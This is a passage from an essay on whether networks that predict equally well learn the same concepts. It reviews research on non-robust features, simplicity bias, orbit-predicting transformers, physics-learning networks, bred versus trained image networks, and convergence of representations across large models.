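Equal test scores clearly leave open how a network will generalise, but it is harder to draw conclusions about its concepts. The two small networks above both use colour and shape, and differ only in how much weight they give each. The fifty image classifiers may likewise have had much the same features in different proportions. They were also never empirically equivalent, because they gave different results on pixelated photographs, so this is a case of temporary underdetermination. Such experiments depend on finding an input on which two networks disagree, so they can't reveal anything about predictors that agree on every input.

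### Features that people cannot see

Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a network call a dog a cat. Researchers call the altered photograph an *adversarial example*, and many had regarded such mistakes as faults in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change often alters something in the image that helps predict the label.

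They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the feature is *useful* when it is positively correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if some positive correlation remains after an opponent has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set of small changes:

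$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To test whether ordinary photographs contain such features, the group chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The group then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

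On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network gets 95.3 percent right. A network trained on the apparently mislabelled images, with the new classes chosen at random, still got 63.3 percent. Visible features may have contributed a little to this result, because the alterations can slightly strengthen them too. The group therefore also ran a version in which the new class depended on the old one, so every dog might become a cat, for instance. A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

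This is strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive features that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Different networks also seem to share some of these features, so networks may become more alike without becoming more like people. Of five architectures trained on the altered images, the ones that learned best from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

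In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether non-robust features are artefacts or real patterns. They are not accidents of the training sample, since they also help classify new photographs, but those photographs came from the same collection. Suppose that one hospital treats the most serious cases and its scanner leaves a faint mark on every image. The mark would predict serious illness in held-out images from the same hospitals but reveal nothing about the disease, so it would be both a real pattern and an artefact. Testing non-robust features on images from other sources would help to show which of them are like this.

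Some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples that taught a new network nothing that generalised. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features should be called real. I think the 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues establishes that non-robust features predict labels, which is all the argument from precedent needs, but leaves open whether they would be useful outside the dataset.

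### Categories without a word

If a network relies on a pattern that nobody can see, people probably have no word for it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's outputs could have meanings that no human expression has. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else into a data-mining system. The system identifies a crucial factor and flags several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it.

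The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it might be a cause that cuts across categories such as disease and violence, and people would hardly know what to look for. Cappelen and Dever think a system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own conventions could be even stranger. People at least know that the data-mining system's output sorts things into a category, but they might not know even that much about the maps.

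Some philosophers, following Quine and Donald Davidson, would reply that we can always translate a speaker by working out what the speaker believes and wants. Cappelen and Dever answer that an AI system may have no beliefs or desires to work out. Even if it does, its categories may sort things differently from any of ours. They suggest that people could then settle for a similar or partly overlapping human concept, or adopt the system's category.

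People could adopt the category just by inventing a word. "Gloobish" might mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Or people might use the light only to identify the feature, and "gloobish" would then name the feature itself. If the engineers had wired the light to something else, different things would have been gloobish under the first definition but not under the second.

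Underspecification is a problem for both ways of introducing the word. Fifty copies of the system with different seeds might flash for the same patients and birds in all the data so far, but for different things next year. The meaning of "gloobish" would then depend on which copy people had consulted. This is not an objection to Cappelen and Dever, who claim only that alien meanings are possible. But it would be sensible to check whether other copies flash for the same things before adopting a new word from a machine.

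### What plays the part of entrenchment

Goodman chose "green" over "grue" because people had used "green" so often. A new network has no such history. Which of the fitting rules it learns depends on its *architecture* (the arrangement of its layers and connections), its *optimiser* (the procedure that adjusts its weights), and its data.

A network's architecture makes some functions more likely than others even before training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions that give a 0 or a 1 for every combination of seven inputs that are themselves 0 or 1. There are 128 combinations and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Setting a network's weights at random many times, and recording which function it computes each time, gives an estimate of the probability $P(f)$ of each function $f$. If all functions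 were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice, but random networks produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. As with rival theories that make the same predictions, the choice among functions that fit the data equally well then depends on these prior probabilities. By combining $P(f)$ with a measure of how well each function fits, the group accurately predicted which functions networks would learn through a standard form of gradient descent. They could also alter $P(f)$ by moving the networks between an orderly regime and a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The design separates the effects of architecture and data unusually well, but this experiment used functions of only seven inputs, far fewer than the thousands in a photograph.

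Researchers have also found evidence of a *simplicity bias* beyond such small cases. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), deep transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, typically learn how a few inputs interact before they learn more complicated interactions.

The optimiser can also add a bias. If the colour-and-shape network's two weights start at zero, gradient descent takes both to ½. Of all the perfect solutions, this has the smallest sum of squared weights, ½ compared with 1 for colour alone. Zhang and colleagues showed that linear models more generally end up at the solution with the smallest sum. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small amounts to a strong preference for functions that a short program can compute.

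Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that calling this bias "simplicity" explains why it works. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a small enough *class* of functions, its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to write it down. The small network illustrates their point. Suppose the engineer records colour as 3 or −3 and leaves shape as it was. From a start at zero, gradient descent now reaches $w_c = 0.3$ and $w_s = 0.1$. The output for a red circle, which was exactly zero before, is

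$$3 \times 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

so the network now sorts it firmly by colour. The smallest weights have come to favour a different rule because the engineer changed a unit. The classical theorem wouldn't help with the red circle either, since it assumes that new data come from the same source as the old.

Adding one red circle labelled A to the training images would settle the matter, because the weights must then satisfy $w_c - w_s = 1$ as well as $w_c + w_s = 1$, and only sorting by colour meets both conditions. Data can also introduce human categories, because people decide what to photograph and how to label it. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that datasets may contain simple patterns partly because of how people assemble them.

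Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested how the *amount* of data affects the choice between colour and shape. Their networks had to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, colour indicated the right answer for 75 percent of the images and the shape of the digit always did. The theory they tested treats learning as compression. Describing a rule takes $L$ bits, and correcting its mistakes takes an average of $h$ bits for each of $N$ images, so the network should use the rule with the lowest total, $L + Nh$. It should switch from colour to shape at

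$$N = \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{colour}}}{h_{\text{colour}} - h_{\text{shape}}}$$

A rule that is right 75 percent of the time leaves about 0.81 bits per image to correct, and a perfect rule leaves none. If the shape rule took 1,000 bits more to describe, the switch would come at about 1,230 images. If every image shows a red square or a blue circle, neither rule makes mistakes, so more images of the same kind would never produce a switch.

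The real networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had more. As the researchers varied the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks were small and the features easy to separate. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by how slowly the same kind of network learned it, so the theory predicts what such networks will do but doesn't give a standard of simplicity that holds for every learner.

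In another experiment, Marty and colleagues changed 15 percent of the labels, so that the digit's shape predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. They also put one of 100 watermarks at the edge of each image. With half of the watermarks, green meant a low digit and red a high one, and with the other half the colours were reversed, so a network that memorised all 100 could read the label from the colour. When trained on a moderate number of images, the networks used the digit's shape, as a person would. With many more images, they switched to the watermarks, which predicted the label better.

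## Networks that predict motion well without the textbook laws

Several groups have trained networks on simulated planets, springs and pendulums, which brings the work closer to the historical cases. The researchers wrote the simulations, so they know which laws produced the data and can compare those laws with what a network has learned.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million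 adjustable weights to predict the next position, with each coordinate given as one of 7,000 numbered bins.

Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating a planet's last position.

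Researchers often search such a network's activations for physical quantities to find out what it has learned, but then they have to decide which maps from activations to quantities to allow. Vafa and colleagues avoided this choice by using an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples.

The probe is easiest to follow in a game they also used. A counter stands on the first of five squares in a row, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it in place. The network sees only lists of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the counter on the second square, so a network that kept track of the square should treat those lists alike. The probe tests this as follows:

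1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 lists of moves according to the square where each one ends.
2. Train a copy of the network briefly on those 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for lists it has not seen.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 retrained copies.

One score measures how often lists that end on the same square get the same answer, and the other measures how often lists that end on different squares get different answers. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM was just as good at naming a legal move as the transformer, but it generalised much more as if it kept track of the square.

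For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses, and the labels are random linear functions of those numbers. Many functions fit 100 examples, so a new orbit has no single right answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network should have given two orbits similar answers whenever the oracle did, but it often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. It also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

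This is good evidence that the network had no strong bias towards Newton's variables, but weaker evidence that it had no coherent representation of orbits at all. A learner that stored each orbit as an ellipse and the planet's place on it could predict positions perfectly and still learn a function of velocity poorly from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only for a world model specified in advance.

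The researchers did test one alternative, using the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. Networks trained on lists of moves tended to treat such boards alike, and when the researchers retrained one to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same next moves as the real one. This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move. But boards that allow the same moves now often allow different ones later, so a network that always predicted legal moves could not permanently discard the difference between them. More likely, the network keeps some of this information but does not rely on it when learning a new task.

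### Force laws that change with the sample

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network directly on gravitational force, which in Newton's law is $Gm_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. They took the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points, and trained it further to predict the rest. The network predicted the forces poorly, but an oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states predicted them well, so the labelled examples contained enough information.

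Next, they retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in a much larger collection of solar systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Each sample stood for a different galaxy, and the search found a different law for each one:

| Sample | Recovered law for the force |
|---|---|
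| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \big/ \left(\frac{1}{r} + m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

One might suspect that the task was unfair, because a planet's mass cancels out of its own motion. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives an acceleration that depends only on the sun's mass $M$:

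$$a = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

Doubling the planet's mass doubles the force on it but leaves its orbit practically unchanged, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from the positions alone. The researchers largely addressed this problem. In the first test, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the second, they gave the network the true force at two points of every test orbit. Under Newton's law, if the force is 8 units at a distance of 2, it must be 2 units at a distance of 4, whatever the masses are. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

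I am less convinced that the network used a different law of gravity for each galaxy. The five samples came from the predictions of a single retrained network. If no short formula describes those predictions, the search will return whichever formula fits each sample best, and the results will vary. The second law in the table always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, whatever the mass, and does not include distance, so the search seems more likely to have failed than to have found a strange law.

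The experiment therefore suggests a patchwork of local rules, not a rival ontology of gravity. Such a patchwork can predict well. Between distances of 1 and 1.1, a straight line joining the ends of the force curve $1/r^2$ stays within about 1 percent of it. Extended to a distance of 2, the same line gives a force of −0.74 instead of 0.25, so the sun would push the planet away. With enough short lines, a predictor can cover all the distances in its training data without containing an inverse-square law. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this kind of competence *fractured understanding*. It captures real regularities, but it consists of fragments that are each reliable in a limited area, and its variables don't match the natural ones of the system.

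A model can have the right concept without using it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times, with the strength of the force at 10 of them. The instructions mentioned a planet and a sun but did not say that the 10 values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not reliably apply it to unlabelled numbers.

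### Ellipses or forces

The network may also have failed with forces because of how the researchers presented space to it. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that started out random. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those of distant bins, and the network had to learn that bin 3,501 lies next to bin 3,502.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction along which the trained network's embeddings lined up in the order of the coordinates. The best direction had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Because the bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), this leaves a typical error of about 11 units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the best directions, it broke up into four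 fuzzy clouds.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker for learning gravity, because calculating $1/r^2$ requires a reliable distance. This may be a little strong, since the network predicted positions to a small fraction of a unit and so must have held the information in some form. They also allow that the map could be nonlinear. Still, a rule that applies at all distances is harder to learn when the distances are hard to read from the map.

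In a simpler task with sine waves, they found that the shortfall in the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the amount of training data $D$ roughly as

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, so finer bins need considerably more data. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their next networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but that change let errors build up. A network that forecasts many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much better at recovering from such errors.

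They then varied the *context length*, the number of earlier positions that the network can use. In their simulations one planet orbits a fixed sun, with units that make $GM$ equal to 1. Two positions are almost enough to work out the next one from the force. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}(\Delta t)^2$$

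The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and their time step of 0.2, suppose the last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line gives (1.0199, 0.1987), and the force changes this to (0.9799, 0.1987). The planet's true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

With a hundred earlier positions, a network could instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. To tell the two methods apart, Liu and colleagues used *linear probes*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. They probed for the force and for quantities that describe the ellipse, such as half its length and half its width, and reported the best result from any layer:

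| Context length | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short context represented forces almost perfectly, and the one with the long context did the same for ellipses. The long-context network made better predictions, so an engineer choosing between them on accuracy alone would have chosen the one that represented ellipses.

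The noise in the training probably helps to explain this. At the level that worked best, each coordinate was off by about 0.1, which makes a speed calculated from two neighbouring positions wrong by about 0.7, while a planet on the circular orbit above moves at a speed of 1. A network given a hundred positions can reduce this error by averaging over many of them, and fitting an ellipse is a good way to do so.

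The probes are limited too, because they don't establish that the network uses the force to make its predictions. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, so any network that encodes that position also encodes the force in some form. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 reflects only how easily a linear map can recover the force. Still, the pattern reverses so neatly between the two kinds of quantity that it is hard to dismiss as an accident of the probes.

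Of the experiments on motion, this one comes closest to producing rival theories. Both networks predict well, and each seems to have an orderly set of basic quantities that differs from the other's. But the translation between them is short. If a planet has position $\mathbf{r} = (x, y)$ and velocity $\mathbf{v} = (v_x, v_y)$, half the length of its ellipse, $a$, and half the width, $b$, follow from

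$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{|\mathbf{r}|} - |\mathbf{v}|^2, \qquad b = |x v_y - y v_x|\,\sqrt{a}$$

For example, a planet at distance 1 from the sun, moving at speed 1.2 perpendicular to the line between them, has $a \approx 1.79$ and $b \approx 1.60$. The two descriptions agree exactly for one planet and a fixed sun, but this underdetermination is temporary. If a second planet pulled on the first, the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse, but a method based on forces would need only one more term. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

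Whether a network learned ellipses or forces depended on a design choice about how much of the past its architecture let it use. All the networks were trained on the same kind of data to predict the next position. This counts against the idea that success at prediction leads a learner to one set of concepts. It also means engineers have a good deal of influence over which concepts a network acquires, at least when they know the alternatives in advance.

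Building physics into a network can also improve its forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) again used numbered bins and trained some of their networks to output a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. This improved long forecasts, even though the networks did not use the angular momentum output to make them. For pendulums, they compared a network that repeatedly predicts features of the next image with one that learns equations of motion and uses them to predict the pendulum's movement. Over 400 steps, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle was 0.88 radians for the first network and 0.22 for the second. But networks that output physical quantities more accurately did not always make better long forecasts.

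### Choosing from 172 terms

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built networks that have to put together an explicit law of motion. Each network receives a position $x$ and a velocity $y$, and learns a function $S(x, y)$ that can play the part of an energy. A fixed layer then calculates derivatives of $S$ and combines them into possible terms for the acceleration. Write $S_x$ for the rate at which $S$ changes with $x$, $S_{xx}$ for the rate at which $S_x$ changes with $x$, and so on. There are four basic quantities, $x$, $y$, $S_x$ and $S_y$. The layer can leave each one alone or multiply it by one or two of six others, which are $S_{xx}$, $S_{yy}$, $S_{xy}$ and their inverses. The number of terms is therefore

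$$4 + 6 \times 4 + 6 \times 6 \times 4 = 172$$

The network predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms, and training pushes it to use few, small weights.

The first test was a harmonic oscillator whose acceleration is $-x$. After 10,000 steps of training, the network's average squared error was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and it reproduced the motion accurately. But it still had 42 significant weights (the number needed to make up 99 percent of the weights' total size), while the textbook law has one term.

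The 42 terms are mostly different ways of writing one short law, though together they look like an alien theory of the spring. Suppose the network learns $S = x^2 + y^2 + xy$. Then $S_{xx}$ is 2 everywhere and $S_{xy}$ is 1, so $S_{xx}x$ is $2x$ and $S_{xy}x$ is $x$. The network can get $-x$ from the first term with a weight of −½, from the second with a weight of −1, or from any suitable mixture. Fu and colleagues found that the significant terms were strongly correlated and fell into three groups: multiples of $x$, of $y$ and of $S_x$.

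Fu and colleagues also trained 50 networks from different random seeds on each of four systems: the oscillator, a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and an oscillator that obeys special relativity. The weights varied a great deal between seeds. To compare the networks, they reduced each one's weighted terms to the single combination that varied most. For most seeds, this combination accounted for over 80 percent of the variation, and it usually correlated strongly between networks. They concluded that two of these networks, which they call AI scientists, do agree.

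The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. According to an appendix, the combination mainly corresponds to the true acceleration in these simple systems. All the successful networks had learned to predict that acceleration, so we would expect them to agree about it whatever theory they used.

In another experiment, the networks met the systems one after another and had to use the same weighted sum for all of them. The researchers then checked whether each network's $S$ looked more like a Hamiltonian, which adds kinetic energy $T$ and potential energy $V$, or a Lagrangian, which subtracts one from the other. (Whether these are two theories or one depends on which of their features one treats as essential.) They fitted $S$ with

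$$c_1 T + c_2 V$$

and called it Hamiltonian if $c_1$ and $c_2$ had the same sign, and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. With only the oscillator or the pendulum, more than 90 percent of the networks were Hamiltonian. As the researchers added further systems, the balance shifted to the Lagrangian. A separate test measured how well each theory's terms could be recovered from a network's own. For a double pendulum, the $R^2$ was 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic oscillator, both were above 0.999.

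The shift is largely a result of the coordinates. The Hamiltonian law uses momentum, but the networks received velocity. For an ordinary body of mass 1 the two are equal, so the Hamiltonian law works. In relativity they differ. With the speed of light set to 1, the true acceleration of the relativistic oscillator is

$$-x\,(1 - y^2)^{3/2}$$

If one treats velocity as momentum in the usual energy of this oscillator, the Hamiltonian law still gives an acceleration of $-x$, which is about 54 percent too large at half the speed of light. The Lagrangian law, which was designed for velocities, gives the right answer. Fu and colleagues concede that their coordinates kept the Hamiltonian from reaching a low error, and that the shift is therefore "not extremely surprising".

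The researchers also chose the 172 terms, which include both parts of the Lagrangian law. They suggest that this space contains no third description of classical mechanics. They may be right, but the network could only weigh the terms it was given, so it could not have found a description built from other terms. The shift from one theory to the other shows the limits of the training set-up. A network can also have a lot of redundancy without contradicting the textbook laws, as the 42 terms show.

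### Two networks that draw the same skull

The motion experiments compare networks on samples of their behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough that their whole behaviour can be seen at once. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel. Each neuron inside the network also has a value at every pixel, so those values can be displayed as a picture too.

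One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and produced variations on the ones they liked. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, which produced an image that looks identical to the original.

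The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, a left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the last layer. Changing one weight in the bred network made the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense and nearly always broke the symmetry.

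A one-line picture shows how this can happen. Suppose the brightness at position $x$ should be the same on the left and the right. Either of these formulas will do:

$$w\,|x| \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_R\max(0, x) + w_L\max(0, -x)$$

If every weight is 2, both formulas give a brightness of 6 at $x = 3$ and at $x = -3$. Raising $w$ to 3 in the first formula makes both sides 9. Raising only $w_R$ to 3 in the second makes the right side 9 and leaves the left at 6. The first formula is symmetric for any value of $w$, while the second is symmetric only if its two weights happen to be equal. Kumar and colleagues call the untidy kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because one regularity is split into separate pieces, and entangled because changing one piece disturbs unrelated things.

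The trained network might be just as tidy as the bred one in different coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates for the neurons, and also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The trained network still behaved badly and the bred one still varied sensibly. This is a reasonable answer, though it cannot rule out every redescription. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations of how even a tiny network works can fit it equally well.

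Judged by their pixels, the two skull networks are as close to empirically equivalent as any pair of networks described here. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still differ under intervention. For the skull networks, the intervention is changing a weight.

The difference between the two networks is hardly a disagreement about what exists, because each only turns coordinates into colours and neither represents a skull as an object in the world. The bred network has parts that correspond to a mouth and an eye, while the trained one seems to have no parts that a person could name, so the trained one is a patchwork in a stronger sense than the transformer trained on orbits. The architecture cannot explain this contrast, because after the rearrangement the networks had the same architecture and differed in how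 they got their weights.

People chose the ancestors of the bred network at every stage. They would have kept images whose variations also looked good to them, which favours networks where a small change does something a person finds meaningful. The match with human concepts may therefore come largely from human taste, so the bred skull is not strong evidence that an orderly learner would divide a face as we do. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent in general. They expect similar disorder from other methods that pursue a single fixed target, and think gradient descent might produce less of it if used in a more exploratory way.

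Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models are fractured. Their first example is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. They accept that such mistakes become harder to find as models grow, but reply that the trained skull network makes no mistakes either. This is a fair warning against judging a network by its answers, but it is not evidence that the larger models are fractured.

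## How far large models converge on the same representations

The networks that drew the same skull were tiny, and each reproduced only one picture. Large models learn from millions of images or billions of words, and there is evidence that their *representations*, the lists of numbers they compute for each input, become more alike as the models improve. If so, success on enough varied data might determine much about a predictor's concepts, even though success on one narrow task does not.

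Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their task or type of training data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On their view, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner will arrive at the same model of that world from either. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), much of the early work comparing representations had looked only at vision models.

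### Comparing neighbours

Two models may use different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't compare their representations number by number. Instead, they compare which items each model places near one another. Suppose an image model receives photographs of five things and a language model receives their captions. Real models place each item in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a line is enough here:

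| Item | Image model: position | Image model: nearest item | Language model: position | Language model: nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | Wolf | 1 | Cat |
| Wolf | 1 | Dog | 3 | Dog |
| Cat | 4 | Wolf | 0 | Dog |
| Car | 10 | Truck | 21 | Truck |
| Truck | 12 | Car | 25 | Car |

The nearest items match for the wolf, the car and the truck, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Chance would give 0.25, because each item has four possible neighbours. With more items, researchers usually count the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one. If the two models share $m_i$ of the $k$ neighbours they give item $i$, the score for $n$ items is

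$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_n}{nk}$$

This score ignores distances, so it would stay the same if the vehicles were twice as far from the animals in the language model. Other measures compare the whole arrangement. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all ten pairs of items from closest to furthest in each model and correlates the two rankings, which gives 0.73 here. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two models' full tables of similarities and depends most on the main divisions, such as the one between animals and vehicles.

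Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using photographs of places. The models that did well on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations than the ones that did badly. The team then compared vision models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia, measuring the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the average share reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

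They expect convergence partly because each new task rules out some representations, much as one labelled red circle ruled out sorting by shape. They also give a mathematical argument about learners that judge whether two observations tend to occur close together. The best such learner represents observations $a$ and $b$ by lists of numbers $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ whose product satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

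If dogs and leads appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.4, whether a learner sees them or reads about them. A learner trained on images and one trained on text therefore arrive at the same similarities. But the argument requires every event to have exactly one image and one description, with nothing lost in either, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely so. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and a photograph cannot convey a belief in free speech.

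### Correcting for size

Some measures give larger models higher scores even when the representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to two causes. The first is width, the number of numbers a model uses for each item. In a very wide space, random items are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two tables of similarities look alike, with large values where an item meets itself and small values elsewhere. If two models each assign $d$ random numbers to each of $n$ items, their CKA is about

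$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for models of width 256 and 0.8 for models of width 4,096. Real representations are less random, so the effect is smaller but still grows with width.

The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a good match, and two with 40 layers offer 1,600.

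To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images had the wrong ones, and searched for the best match again. After many shuffles, they found the score $c$ that only 5 percent of them exceeded. They then converted the original score $T$ to

$$\frac{T-c}{1-c}$$

or to zero if $T$ was below $c$. If $T$ is 0.16 and $c$ is 0.02, for example, the corrected score is about 0.14.

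Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

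In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison varies two things at once. Neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counts how many links two models share. In the five-item example, the image model's links are dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–truck. The language model's are cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–truck. They share two of four, for a score of 0.5.

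On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with ability after the correction, and its correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. Some of that correlation was inevitable, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the set.

You and colleagues also tested how closely the distances agree. They gave each shared link a weight of

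$$\left(\frac{\text{shorter distance}}{\text{longer distance}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

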